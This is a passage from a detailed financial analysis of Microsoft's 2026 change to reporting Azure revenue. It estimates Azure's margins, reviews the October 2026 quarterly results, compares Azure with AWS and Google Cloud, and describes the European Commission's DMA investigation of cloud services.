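Observers mostly welcomed the revenue figure but differed over how useful it was. According to Techzine, the new structure made Azure's size particularly clear. Jason Ader, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, had welcomed the removal of per-user subscriptions from Azure in August 2024 for a similar reason. "We got more visibility on Azure," he said, according to Newsio's *Microsoft revamps reporting structure to give better visibility into cloud consumption revenue* (2024).

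Thurrott calls the disclosure a "minor victory" but objects that Microsoft still won't discuss Azure's profitability or its true spending on AI. eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026) agrees that the change closes a longstanding gap, but argues that revenue alone can't show whether AI spending is helping or hurting Azure's finances. eWeek's criticism is harder to answer, because Azure's revenue could keep growing at 40% while each new dollar of it earned less profit, and the new Azure line wouldn't show the difference.

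### What the Microsoft Cloud margin still shows

The rising cost of the cloud is still visible in the gross margin Microsoft publishes for Microsoft Cloud, which includes Microsoft 365 and other cloud products as well as Azure. The quarterly figures for fiscal 2025 come from Microsoft's October 2025 release, and those for fiscal 2026 come from its July 2026 release. The segment margins are calculated from the restated accounts.

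| Quarter | Intelligent Cloud | Agents and Infra | Microsoft Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 64.2% | 73.0% | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | 63.2% | 72.3% | 70% |
| January–March 2025 | 61.5% | 71.7% | 69% |
| April–June 2025 | 60.4% | 71.2% | 68% |
| July–September 2025 | 60.1% | 71.3% | 68% |
| October–December 2025 | 58.8% | 70.0% | 67% |
| January–March 2026 | 56.4% | 68.9% | 66% |
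| April–June 2026 | 57.1% | 68.5% | 65% |

Over these two years the Microsoft Cloud margin fell by 6 points, compared with 7 points for Intelligent Cloud and 4.5 points for Agents and Infra. Anyone who followed the cloud margin would have noticed the trend, which is the best reply to the charge of concealment. However, Microsoft publishes that margin only as a whole-number percentage, without a breakdown of costs.

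In the June 2026 quarter, the merger would have hidden a 0.7-point rise in Intelligent Cloud's margin, while the margins of Microsoft Cloud and of Agents and Infra fell. Hood told investors that GitHub Copilot's margins had improved during the quarter after the change in pricing, and that heavier use of Microsoft 365 Copilot had slightly reduced the Office segment's margin compared with a year earlier. Investors could see that AI costs were starting to reduce Office's margin only because Microsoft still reported that segment separately.

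Hood attributed the fall in the Microsoft Cloud margin to Azure's growing share of sales, investment in AI infrastructure and heavier use of AI products, partly offset by efficiency gains. A growing share of Azure lowers the average only if Azure's margin is below it. Azure's gross margin in fiscal 2026 was therefore under 66%, and Intelligent Cloud's accounts imply it was at least 43%.

Narrowing the range requires a guess about the other products. Microsoft Cloud had revenue of $214.4 billion and a gross margin of 66%, so its gross profit was about $141.5 billion. Products other than Azure brought in 214.4 − 101.9 = $112.5 billion of the revenue. If their gross margin was m, then:

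Azure's gross margin = (141.5 − 112.5 × m) ÷ 101.9

| Assumed margin of the other products | Azure's gross margin |
|---|---|
| 70% | 62% |
| 75% | 56% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 85% | 45% |

Rounding in the 66% adds an error of about one point either way. The old Office segment had a gross margin of 82%, but it included licences for software that customers run themselves, which cost Microsoft very little to supply. The cloud products alone probably had a lower margin, perhaps 75% to 80%, which would put Azure's between 51% and 56%.

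Intelligent Cloud's results provide a rough check. Its gross profit was $79.9 billion, and its products other than Azure had revenue of $35.9 billion. If those products had an average gross margin between 70% and 80%, Azure's was between 50% and 54%. The two methods agree fairly well, so the low to mid-50s is a reasonable estimate of Azure's gross margin percentage for fiscal 2026. Only the calculation with the Microsoft Cloud margin will work for later years.

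That calculation is even less reliable for measuring change, because the same published percentages are consistent with either a clear decline in Azure's margin or almost none. If the other products had a margin of 80% in both years, Azure's margin fell from 54% in fiscal 2025 to 51% in fiscal 2026. But if heavier use of Copilot had lowered the other products' margin to 77% in fiscal 2026, Azure's margin would still have been 54% that year.

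In the old accounts, the Office segment's gross margin rose over fiscal 2026 as a whole, so the extra costs were probably mostly in Azure and GitHub. From July 2026, Microsoft no longer reports Office as a separate segment, so this check isn't possible for later periods. The October results will cover margins after that change.

### What stays unpublished

Each of the main missing figures has a published relative, but none is a good substitute:

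| Unpublished figure | Closest published figure | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Azure's gross profit | Microsoft Cloud gross margin of 66% (FY26) | Other products supply more than half of the revenue |
| Azure's operating profit | Agents and Infra operating margin of 50.9% (FY26) | Azure supplies 38% of the revenue |
| AI's share of Azure revenue | AI revenue of more than $37 billion a year (March 2026) | It covers all of Microsoft |
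| OpenAI's share of Azure revenue | $24.1 billion from OpenAI (FY26) | Some of it may count as other revenue |
| Azure's capital expenditure | $41 billion (June 2026 quarter) | It covers all of Microsoft |

Microsoft used to disclose how much AI contributed to Azure's growth. For the March 2025 quarter, it reported that Azure had grown 33%, including 16 points from AI services, or nearly half of the growth. In August 2024, Reuters described Microsoft as one of the few big companies that separated out AI's contribution, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Microsoft has since stopped doing so for Azure, just as AI has become more important to it. The AI total it still discloses, last updated on its April 2026 call, doesn't show how much belongs to Azure.

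The restated dollar figures make outside estimates easier to test. In July 2025 SiliconANGLE (2025) published an estimate by theCUBE Research that AI services had contributed "19% of Azure's growth in the quarter, exceeding $3 billion". Azure's revenue that quarter was $20.7 billion, up 39% from about 20.7 ÷ 1.39 = $14.9 billion a year earlier, so it had grown by about $5.8 billion. A 19% share of that growth is only $1.1 billion. If the estimate meant 19 percentage points of the 39% growth, AI services contributed 0.19 × 14.9 = $2.8 billion, which is much closer to the stated amount. AI would then have supplied about half of the growth, as in the quarter before.

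Capital expenditure is the hardest of these figures to divide. About two thirds of the $41 billion spent in the June 2026 quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, which Azure's customers, Microsoft's applications and its researchers all use. The $45.2 billion that Bishop reported for the September quarter also covers the whole company. Comparing either amount with Azure's revenue exaggerates what Azure costs, because some of the equipment earns revenue through Microsoft 365 or supports research.

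Total capital expenditure has also become harder to compare over time. From July 2026 Microsoft assumes that its data centres will last 25 years instead of 15. Under US accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's life generally counts as a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in capital expenditure. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a 15-year building but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more new leases will count as operating leases, which Microsoft leaves out. Hood said in July that the change reduced expected capital expenditure for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion, although investment plans were otherwise the same.

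## October 2026: the first results in the new format

Azure revenue was $33.2 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, up 48% from a year earlier and about $0.7 billion above the top of Microsoft's forecast. Microsoft published the figure on 28 October, in its first results under the new structure. In September, it had published Azure revenue for eight earlier quarters, but this was the first quarterly figure released with a set of results. Some reports, including *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026), mistakenly called it the first quarterly Azure revenue that Microsoft had ever given.

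The results beat the forecast everywhere:

| | Forecast | Result | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | $32.2–32.5 billion | $33.17 billion | +48% |
| Agents and Infra (includes Azure) | $75.15–75.75 billion | $76.8 billion | +25% |
| Devices and Consumer | $14.70–15.20 billion | $15.48 billion | −3% |
| Whole company | $89.85–90.95 billion | $92.28 billion | +19% |

The growth rates come from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results release, and the more exact dollar figures come from Wheatley's *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (2026). The dollar forecast for Azure applies the official range of 44–45% growth in constant currency to the previous year's revenue. Azure also grew 48% in constant currency. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026) mentions a forecast of about 45%, but Microsoft gave that forecast in July for the older,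 broader definition of Azure.

*微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports an operating profit of $40.558 billion for Agents and Infra. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports $45.92 billion for the whole company, which leaves $5.36 billion for Devices and Consumer (45.92 − 40.56). The operating margins were therefore 53% for Agents and Infra and 35% for Devices and Consumer. Operating profit in Agents and Infra grew 24%, so it was about $32.7 billion a year earlier (40.56 ÷ 1.24). The segment contributed about $7.9 billion of the company's $8.0 billion increase in operating profit.

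In Devices and Consumer, revenue from Windows licences and devices fell 22%. Search and advertising revenue grew 10% to $6.55 billion, or 12% after deducting payments to the partners that carry Microsoft's ads. Rijo (2026) points out in *Microsoft's search and ad sales, now with LinkedIn, gain 10% to $6.6bn* that advertisers can no longer see how Bing is doing by itself, because the figure now includes LinkedIn's advertising. In July Microsoft had forecast mid-single-digit growth for search alone, and nobody outside the company can check whether it met that forecast.

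### What the dollar figure adds

With revenue in dollars, a reader can work out how much of Microsoft's growth came from Azure. Total revenue a year earlier was $77,673 million, which is the half-year total of $158,946 million less the December quarter's $81,273 million in the accounts reproduced by Fortune (2026). In millions of dollars:

- Azure's revenue rose by 33,165 − 22,384 = 10,781.
- The company's revenue rose by 92,279 − 77,673 = 14,606, so Azure supplied 74% of the increase.
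- Azure's share of revenue was 33,165 ÷ 92,279 = 35.9%, up from 28.8%.
- Everything else grew from 55,289 to 59,114, or 6.9%.

The rest of Agents and Infra did better than that, growing 11%. Devices and Consumer had revenue of about 15.48 ÷ 0.97 = $16.0 billion a year earlier, which leaves 77.7 − 16.0 = $61.7 billion for Agents and Infra. Without Azure, the segment's revenue rose from 61.7 − 22.4 = $39.3 billion to 76.8 − 33.2 = $43.6 billion.

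The dollar figures also show that Azure's quarterly growth was much the same in the September quarter as in the June quarter, even though its annual growth rate jumped from 42% to 48%. Revenue rose by $3,748 million, or 12.7%, from the previous quarter, after rising 13.1% in the June quarter. The September quarter was also a day longer. Revenue per day rose 11.5%, compared with 11.9% in the June quarter.

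The annual rate rose because a slow quarter dropped out of the comparison. Annual growth compounds the last four quarterly increases. The new quarter's 12.7% increase replaced the 8.1% increase of the September 2025 quarter, which raised annual growth from 42.0% to 48% (1.420 × 1.127 ÷ 1.081 = 1.48). Azure's growth had sped up, but most of that change had happened by June. Outsiders could not do this calculation before September 2026.

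Azure also passed half of Microsoft Cloud revenue for the first time under the new definition, rising from 49.6% in the June quarter ($29.4 billion of $59.3 billion) to 52.0% in the September quarter ($33.2 billion of $63.9 billion).

### Why Azure beat the forecast

Hood gave two main causes on the call with analysts (Microsoft, *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The first was Foundry, the part of Azure where customers build AI applications with a choice of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Its revenue more than tripled in a year. Engineers had got more work out of the company's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, and Microsoft gave the freed capacity to Foundry customers.

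Prices helped as well. Microsoft charges for AI models by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word, and Hood said revenue per token was higher than expected. This partly reflects which models customers chose. Nadella said Azure's OpenAI service had benefited from big advances in OpenAI's models, and the best models cost more to use.

The second cause was ordinary computing. Microsoft found general-purpose processors (CPUs) it was not fully using and rented out the spare capacity. Hood thought people underestimated this part, since AI agents also need CPUs, storage and memory.

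Both causes involve machines Microsoft already had. New capacity must have contributed too, because the company opened 24 data centres in the quarter and cut the time between delivery and use of its newest Nvidia chips by about 20% in its biggest regions. But some capacity it had planned to rent from other companies arrived late, so Azure beat its forecast with less new capacity than Microsoft had expected. Customers still wanted more than it could supply.

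The costs fit this account. Operating expenses were $15.67 billion a year earlier and grew 6%, to about $16.6 billion. Subtracting these and the operating profit of $45.92 billion from revenue of $92.28 billion leaves a cost of revenue of about $29.8 billion. That is within Microsoft's forecast of $29.6–29.8 billion, even though revenue was $1.3 billion above the top of its forecast range. Efficiency and higher prices would produce this result, but late deliveries would also have held costs down.

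Hood put no amount on any of these causes, so their relative importance is unknown. On the call, Karl Keirstead of UBS suggested that strength at OpenAI was probably one reason for the high Azure forecast for the next quarter. Hood's answer covered efficiency, token prices and supply, but not OpenAI. Gabriela Borges of Goldman Sachs pointed out that OpenAI had supplied 11% of the quarter's revenue. In reply, Nadella discussed the quality of OpenAI's models, which matters for what Microsoft sells to others, but not OpenAI's own computing bill.

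Higher payments from OpenAI probably accounted for a large part of Azure's growth. If those payments rose steadily from about $4.2 billion a year earlier to $10 billion, as estimated above, the extra $5.8 billion would be up to 54% of Azure's $10.8 billion increase.

When Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked how much of the AI demand came from established companies and how much from AI start-ups, Nadella named Unilever, Rolls-Royce and an Austrian bank but gave no percentages. He said he wanted a broad set of customers, and that selling a lot of capacity to four of them was "not a business as far as I'm concerned". The remark is odd in a quarter when one customer paid Microsoft $10 billion, but it is reasonable as a goal for Azure. Foundry's 120,000 customers are some evidence of breadth, but without revenue by type of customer, nobody outside Microsoft can tell how close Azure is to that goal.

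### Capital expenditure and the life of a data centre

Microsoft's capital expenditure was $45.2 billion, well short of the "over $50 billion" it had forecast in July. Hood blamed late deliveries from other companies. The July forecast already allowed for the new accounting treatment of leases, so that can't explain the gap. Microsoft also cut its estimate for calendar 2026 from about $175 billion to about $170 billion. It expects the delayed capacity, and the spending on it, in the first half of 2027.

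About three quarters of capital expenditure, or $34 billion, went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Memory and storage had become more expensive, so some of the increase bought no extra computing power. Capital expenditure had been $34.9 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to VectorShift, so it rose 30%. The true rise was probably larger, because Microsoft now leaves out some data centre leases it would have counted a year ago.

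That change came from the longer life Microsoft now assumes for its buildings, which also affects profit through depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its life. A data centre building that cost $1.5 billion adds $60 million a year to expenses over the new 25-year life, compared with $100 million over the old 15-year life.

Investors worry about assumptions like this because a company can raise its profit by assuming that its equipment lasts longer. Here the effect is small because the change covers data centre and office buildings, while most of the money goes on chips, whose assumed life Microsoft did not change. For example, if $1.5 billion of chips lasts six years, the depreciation charge is $250 million a year, regardless of the building's assumed life. Hood said in July that she expected Microsoft to gain only a "minimal benefit" in operating income for the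 year.

Microsoft generated $58.0 billion in cash from operations and paid $39.4 billion for property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of $18.6 billion. The cash payments were lower than capital expenditure mainly because capital expenditure includes $7.4 billion of leases, which Microsoft counts in full when they start but pays for over many years. Hood expects free cash flow to stay positive for the rest of the fiscal year. She also said Microsoft had not yet turned to the debt markets but would raise outside money when the terms were attractive.

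### Margins

Microsoft Cloud's gross margin was 66%, down from 68% a year earlier but up from 65% in the June quarter. Hood attributed the annual decline to Azure's growing share of sales and said the margins of individual products had improved, mostly in Azure.

The new revenue figures allow a rough test of the first claim. Azure's share of Microsoft Cloud rose from about 45.5% to 51.9% in a year. If Azure's gross margin is 25 percentage points below that of the other products, about the middle of the earlier estimates, the shift lowers the average by 0.064 × 25 = 1.6 points. The published decline is two points, but because of rounding it could be anywhere from one to three. Azure's growing share can therefore account for most or all of the decline.

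The improvement in Azure is harder to confirm. If the other products had a gross margin of 80% throughout, Azure's would have been about 54% in September 2025, 50% in June 2026 and 53% in September 2026, each give or take a point for rounding. Azure's margin would therefore have recovered in the latest quarter, but would have been no better than a year before. Some of the recovery may also have come from GitHub Copilot, which counts as part of Microsoft 365 and became more profitable after its pricing changed in June.

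Microsoft's overall operating margin rose from 48.9% to 49.8%, even though the cost of revenue grew about 24%, because operating expenses grew only 6% while revenue grew 19%. The old Intelligent Cloud segment had shown the same pattern.

### The backlog

The commercial backlog was $677 billion at the end of September, up 73% from a year earlier but $1 billion lower than in June. It usually falls in the September quarter. Hood said the fall was smaller than normal because of one large Azure commitment, but did not name the customer.

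Microsoft expected to recognise roughly 30% of the backlog as revenue within twelve months. That was about $203 billion, 29% more than a year before. The part due later had grown 98%, so most of the backlog's growth is in revenue that Microsoft will not recognise until after September 2027. In July Hood had also said how fast the backlog grew without OpenAI, which was 25%, but she didn't update that figure in October.

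The backlog's headline growth rate is about to drop sharply, because the next comparison will be with December 2025, when the backlog was $625 billion and already included OpenAI's $250 billion commitment. A backlog still at $677 billion at the end of December 2026 would have grown by only 8% in a year (677 ÷ 625 − 1), even if no customer had cancelled a commitment.

That week Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, disclosed that it must spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Spread evenly over those 79 months, that is $6.8 billion a year, or about 5% of Azure's revenue at the September quarter's rate, which makes Anthropic a significant customer but a much smaller one than OpenAI.

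### Why one quarter can't measure the return

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter and Azure brought in $33.2 billion, a ratio of $1.36 in company spending to each dollar of Azure sales. That ratio is almost no help in judging whether the spending pays.

A company might spend $12 billion in one quarter on servers that last six years, bring in $4 billion of revenue a year and cost $1 billion a year to run. It earns nothing from them in that first quarter. A year later, it takes in $1 billion a quarter from them and may spend nothing on new ones. Over six years, the servers bring in $24 billion and cost $18 billion ($12 billion to buy and $6 billion to run), for a profit of $6 billion. Someone who looked only at the first quarter would greatly underestimate that profit, and someone who looked only at the later one would greatly overestimate it.

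In Azure's September quarter, much of the new equipment had hardly begun to earn money, and the extra revenue came largely from equipment bought earlier. Not all of the spending was for Azure, either. When Adam Wood of Morgan Stanley asked where future returns would come from, Nadella said Microsoft allocates a single pool of computing capacity according to demand, and the gains would come from every product that used it.

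That may be how the business works, but investors can't check the return on any part of it. They would need several years of Azure's operating profit and the value of the equipment it uses, and Microsoft publishes neither. Hood said she was confident in the return on every dollar of capital spending, but gave no rate.

### The December forecast and the market's response

Microsoft's shares rose about 4% in after-hours trading on 28 October, compared with 0.3% after the September announcement of the new reporting format. The rise can't be credited to Azure alone, because profit per share of $4.89 also beat analysts' forecasts of $4.73, and capital expenditure was lower than analysts had expected.

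For the quarter to December, Microsoft forecast:

| | Forecast | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | $36.0–36.2 billion (calculated) | 49–50% in constant currency |
| Agents and Infra | $80.1–80.7 billion | 24–25% |
| Devices and Consumer | $15.9–16.4 billion | Not given |
| Whole company | $96.0–97.1 billion | 18–19% |
| Cost of revenue | $32.7–32.9 billion | 26–27% |
| Capital expenditure | Over $50 billion | Not given |

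The Azure range is the previous year's $24.129 billion multiplied by 1.49 and 1.50. Growth of 49–50% would be Azure's fastest in the restated accounts, but Azure would need to add only $2.8–3.0 billion to its September-quarter revenue, less than the $3.7 billion it added in that quarter. Its quarterly growth would be 8–9%, down from 12.7%. The rest of Agents and Infra would grow by 9–10% year over year, slightly slower than before.

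Microsoft may well beat this forecast, since it beat its Azure forecasts in both previous quarters. But Hood said the forecast depends on efficiency gains that Microsoft's engineers have yet to find, because some rented GPU capacity would not arrive until 2027. She also warned that token prices could change, and that growth from January will be measured against a period when Azure's growth was already speeding up. Microsoft is due to report the December quarter in late January 2027.

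Wheatley reports that analysts had expected Azure revenue of $32.32 billion. The result was $0.85 billion higher, more than half of the $1.59 billion by which the whole company beat expectations. But the analysts' Azure forecast contained little independent information, because it implied growth of 44.4% (32.32 ÷ 22.384 − 1), which was inside the range that Microsoft had given them.

Speakers on the earnings call still described Azure by its growth rate. None of the seven analysts who asked questions mentioned Azure's revenue in dollars, and Hood and Nadella did not mention the $33.2 billion either. Keirstead called the forecast of 49–50% growth one of the key metrics of the evening, and Brent Thill of Jefferies was pleased to see Azure "approaching 50%". The highlights of Microsoft's release list Azure's 48% growth but not its revenue.

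## Azure beside Amazon and Google, and the European cloud investigation

In the September 2026 quarter, Azure had revenue of $33.2 billion, compared with $46.0 billion for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and $30.7 billion for Google Cloud. Azure is still second, but Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year and could pass Azure's in the December quarter. The ranking depends partly on which products each company counts as cloud, and the three count different ones. The European Commission has been deciding whether to put AWS and Azure under the EU's strictest rules for large technology companies, and some reports have linked the case to Microsoft's new disclosure.

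### Revenue and growth in 2026

Amazon's figures come from its releases for the June quarter (Amazon, 2026) and the September quarter (Amazon, 2026). For Google Cloud, the June revenue comes from Nellis, the June growth rate from Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and the September figures from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
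|---|---|---|---|
| June quarter revenue | $42.2 billion | $29.4 billion | $24.8 billion |
| Growth in a year | 37% | 42% | 82% |
| Revenue added in a year | $11.3 billion | $8.7 billion | $11.2 billion |
| September quarter revenue | $46.0 billion | $33.2 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Growth in a year | 39% | 48% | 103% |
| Revenue added in a year | $13.0 billion | $10.8 billion | $15.5 billion |

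The September-quarter additions are each company's revenue minus its revenue a year earlier, which was $33.0 billion for AWS, according to Amazon (2025), and $15.2 billion for Google Cloud, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*. For the June quarter, dividing revenue by one plus the growth rate gives year-earlier revenue of $30.9 billion for AWS (42.2 ÷ 1.367) and $13.6 billion for Google Cloud (24.8 ÷ 1.82).

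Azure grew faster than AWS in both quarters but added less revenue, because it started from a smaller base. To match the $13.0 billion that AWS added in the September quarter, Azure would have needed to grow 58% from its revenue of $22.4 billion a year earlier.

Azure's revenue rose from 68% of AWS's to 72% in the year to September, but the gap in quarterly revenue widened from $10.6 billion to $12.8 billion. If both kept growing at their September rates, Azure would need more than five years to catch up. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by over 40% in both 2027 and 2028, in which case Azure would take even longer unless its growth also sped up.

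Azure's revenue has risen substantially relative to AWS's since 2022. It was 47% of AWS's in the year to June 2022, according to Nadella's forecast in the Activision documents, and 67% in calendar 2025, based on Nellis's figures of $85.8 billion for Azure and $128.7 billion for AWS. The earlier percentage is less certain, but the definitions are close enough to show that the proportion rose.

Google Cloud is now growing much faster than Azure or Amazon's cloud business. Its revenue was $20 billion in the March quarter, according to Capital Brief's *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth*, and it grew by about 24% in each of the next two quarters to reach $30.7 billion. Azure grew by 13% in each. Microsoft's forecast for the December quarter implies Azure revenue of about $36.1 billion, and Google Cloud would need to grow by 18% to match that. It may well do so,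 although businesses rarely sustain 24% quarterly growth for long.

Google's cloud backlog, the revenue it has under contract, rose from $155 billion in September 2025 to over $460 billion in March 2026. Microsoft's commercial backlog was $627 billion in March, but that includes contracts for Microsoft 365 and other business products, and OpenAI accounts for a large part of it.

### What each company counts as cloud

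AWS is close to the new Azure in scope but somewhat broader. Most of the products in Amazon's releases are things that customers rent and pay for by use, such as computing power, databases and Bedrock, a service that gives access to AI models. But Amazon also lists several finished tools among its AWS news:

- Kiro, an AI agent that writes code.
- AWS Continuum, which finds and repairs security flaws in code.
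- Amazon Quick, an AI assistant that works with email, calendars and files.

Amazon presumably counts these as AWS revenue. Microsoft sells rough equivalents in GitHub Copilot, Security Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it has excluded all three from Azure revenue since September.

AWS is clearly larger than Azure under both the old and new definitions of Azure. The new definition excludes some products, which probably makes Azure 3% to 7% smaller. On the old definition, Azure's September-quarter revenue would have been between 33.2 ÷ 0.97 = $34.2 billion and 33.2 ÷ 0.93 = $35.7 billion, or 74% to 78% of AWS's revenue instead of 72%. This estimate assumes that the removed products stayed the same size relative to Azure after June.

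The comparison with Google Cloud is much less reliable, because Google Cloud's revenue includes Workspace, Google's office software, and outsiders would have to guess how much revenue to subtract for it.

Suppose Workspace brought in $4.0 billion in the September 2026 quarter and $3.5 billion a year earlier (both figures are invented). The rest of Google Cloud would then have grown from 15.2 − 3.5 = $11.7 billion to 30.7 − 4.0 = $26.7 billion, or 128%, which is faster than Google Cloud as a whole. To match Microsoft's forecast for Azure in the December quarter, it would need to grow 35% in one quarter, compared with 18% for Google Cloud as a whole. Google Cloud could therefore pass Azure in reported revenue while its infrastructure business was still several billion dollars a quarter behind.

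### Adding Microsoft 365 to Azure

The alternative is to keep Workspace in Google's figure and add revenue from its Microsoft equivalent, Microsoft 365 cloud, to Azure's. In the March 2026 quarter, Azure had revenue of $26.0 billion and Microsoft 365 cloud had $25.4 billion, a total of $51.4 billion. A year earlier, Azure had $18.5 billion and Microsoft 365 cloud had about $21 billion, a total of about $39.5 billion.

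| March 2026 quarter | Revenue | A year earlier | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | $26.0 billion | $18.5 billion | 40% |
| Azure and Microsoft 365 cloud | $51.4 billion | $39.5 billion | 30% |
| Google Cloud | $20.0 billion | $12.3 billion | 63% |

Google Cloud's revenue was 77% of Azure's but only 39% of the combined revenue of Azure and Microsoft 365. Including Microsoft 365 lowers Microsoft's growth rate in the comparison by ten percentage points, because office software grows more slowly than Azure. But it raises Microsoft's revenue increase for the year from $7.5 billion, slightly less than Google Cloud's $7.7 billion, to $11.9 billion.

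This probably overcorrects. Microsoft 365 cloud includes GitHub, some business subscriptions to Windows, and consumer subscriptions, which Alphabet reports separately from Google Cloud. The bigger problem is that office software supplies about half of the combined Microsoft total and probably a much smaller part of Google Cloud, so the 30% and the 63% describe quite different businesses. Azure alone is the better comparison for readers interested in data centres and AI models, while the combined figure is more useful for comparing all the cloud services a company might buy from Microsoft or Google.

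### Profit

AWS and Google Cloud are reportable segments, so Amazon and Alphabet each publish their cloud unit's operating profit. The more exact AWS figures come from Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

| September 2026 quarter | Operating income | Operating margin | Margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $17.77 billion | 38.6% | 34.6% |
| Google Cloud | $11.12 billion | 36.2% | 23.6% |
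| Azure | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Agents and Infra (includes Azure) | $40.56 billion | 53% | 53% |

Investors can also work out how much of each extra dollar of AWS and Google Cloud revenue became profit, which is a better test of whether growth is profitable. AWS's operating income rose from $11.43 billion to $17.77 billion, a gain of $6.34 billion on $13.0 billion of extra revenue, or 49 cents per dollar. Google Cloud's rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, a gain of $7.53 billion on $15.5 billion of extra revenue, also 49 cents per dollar. In both businesses, profit has so far grown faster than sales despite the cost of AI. Azure may have done as well, but investors can't confirm that from its revenue alone.

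A rough estimate of Azure's operating margin for fiscal 2026 is 34% to 39%, about the same as its rivals' latest margins. Azure's gross margin was probably in the low to mid-50s, and the estimate assumes that operating expenses took 16.7% of its revenue, as they did in Intelligent Cloud, its old segment. The proven minimum for the operating margin is only 21%. Differences of a few points between the companies wouldn't mean much, because each decides how to divide shared costs.

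Cash is harder to compare because the figures cover whole companies, including Amazon's warehouses and Google's search engine. Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet's capital expenditure in the September quarter was a record $51.4 billion and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Amazon had a cash outflow of $42.4 billion over twelve months. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter and still had $18.6 billion of free cash flow. These figures show which company can best afford its spending, but not which cloud business earns the best return on it.

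Amazon gives more detail than Microsoft about AI revenue. It said AWS's AI business had an annual revenue run rate of more than $25 billion in the June quarter, about 15% of AWS's total run rate of $169 billion. Nobody can make the same calculation for Azure because Microsoft's AI figure covers the whole company.

AWS also depends partly on AI companies with which Amazon has financial ties. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have made large, long-term commitments to use Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. OpenAI trained its models only on Microsoft's cloud until the two companies changed their agreement, and by October Amazon was selling access to GPT-6 Astra and other OpenAI models through Bedrock. Azure and AWS therefore increasingly sell the same AI models, and some of the growth at each comes from the same few customers.

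### Market share

Research firms estimate a cloud provider's market share by dividing its revenue by an estimate of the whole market. They used to have to estimate both numbers for Azure. Since September they have been able to use Microsoft's revenue figure, and a firm that had overestimated Azure's revenue would have had good reason to lower its estimate of Azure's share. Firms still have to estimate the size of the market and choose which products belong in it. Different choices can produce gaps like the one in 2022 between Gartner's estimate of Azure's share and Microsoft's own, even when everyone agrees on the revenue.

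Shares of the three companies' combined revenue need no estimate of the market:

| September quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.7% | 41.9% |
| Azure | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| Google Cloud (includes Workspace) | 21.5% | 28.0% |
| Total revenue | $70.6 billion | $109.9 billion |

Azure's share of the three companies' combined cloud revenue fell by 1.5 points in a year when its own revenue grew 48%, because the combined total grew 56%. Compared with AWS alone, Azure was gaining. These shares leave out every other provider, so they are not true market shares, and Google's is larger than it would be for infrastructure alone because its revenue includes Workspace. But Workspace is unlikely to explain Google's gain, because office software revenue rarely doubles in a year.

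### The European investigation

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms many businesses rely on to reach their customers. On 18 November 2025 the European Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). Two concern whether Amazon and Microsoft should be designated as gatekeepers for AWS and Azure. The third concerns whether the DMA's existing duties suit cloud services. Google Cloud is not a candidate for designation in these investigations.

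The Commission told Amazon and Microsoft on 25 June 2026 that its preliminary answer was yes. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) describes AWS as the largest cloud service in the EU and Azure as the second largest. The companies could then inspect the case file and reply in writing.

Bloomberg reported on 2 October that the Commission planned to designate both services as gatekeepers in November, according to *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). The decision was still a draft, and Bloomberg's sources said the date could slip. It apparently did, since there were no reports of a final decision by early December.

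### Why cloud services miss the thresholds

The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain numerical tests. HackerNoon's *European Commission Investigates Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Under DMA* gives the main ones as a market value above €75 billion and more than 45 million monthly users. The law also accepts annual EU revenue of €7.5 billion in place of the market value, and it requires at least 10,000 business users a year. Both user counts include only users in the EU.

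Microsoft and Amazon easily pass the tests of company size, and both are already gatekeepers for other services, such as Windows and Amazon's marketplace. Users of cloud services are harder to count. If a hospital runs its appointment system on Azure, the hospital is Azure's customer, and some of its technicians sign in to Azure. A million patients may book appointments through the system, but they deal only with the hospital, so a count of Azure's direct users would leave them out.

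*Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, a study published by Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, proposes counting as users the people who depend on a cloud service indirectly, through products that other companies run on it. This would reflect the real reach of AWS and Azure much better. But almost any big supplier to businesses would then have millions of users, so the threshold would exclude few of them.

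The Commission took another route that the DMA allows. It can designate a company that misses the thresholds if the company has a significant impact on the EU market, provides an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and holds an entrenched and durable position. For AWS and Azure it pointed to:

- their revenue, and capacity and investment that seem to have outpaced competitors';
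- the cost and difficulty of moving to another provider;
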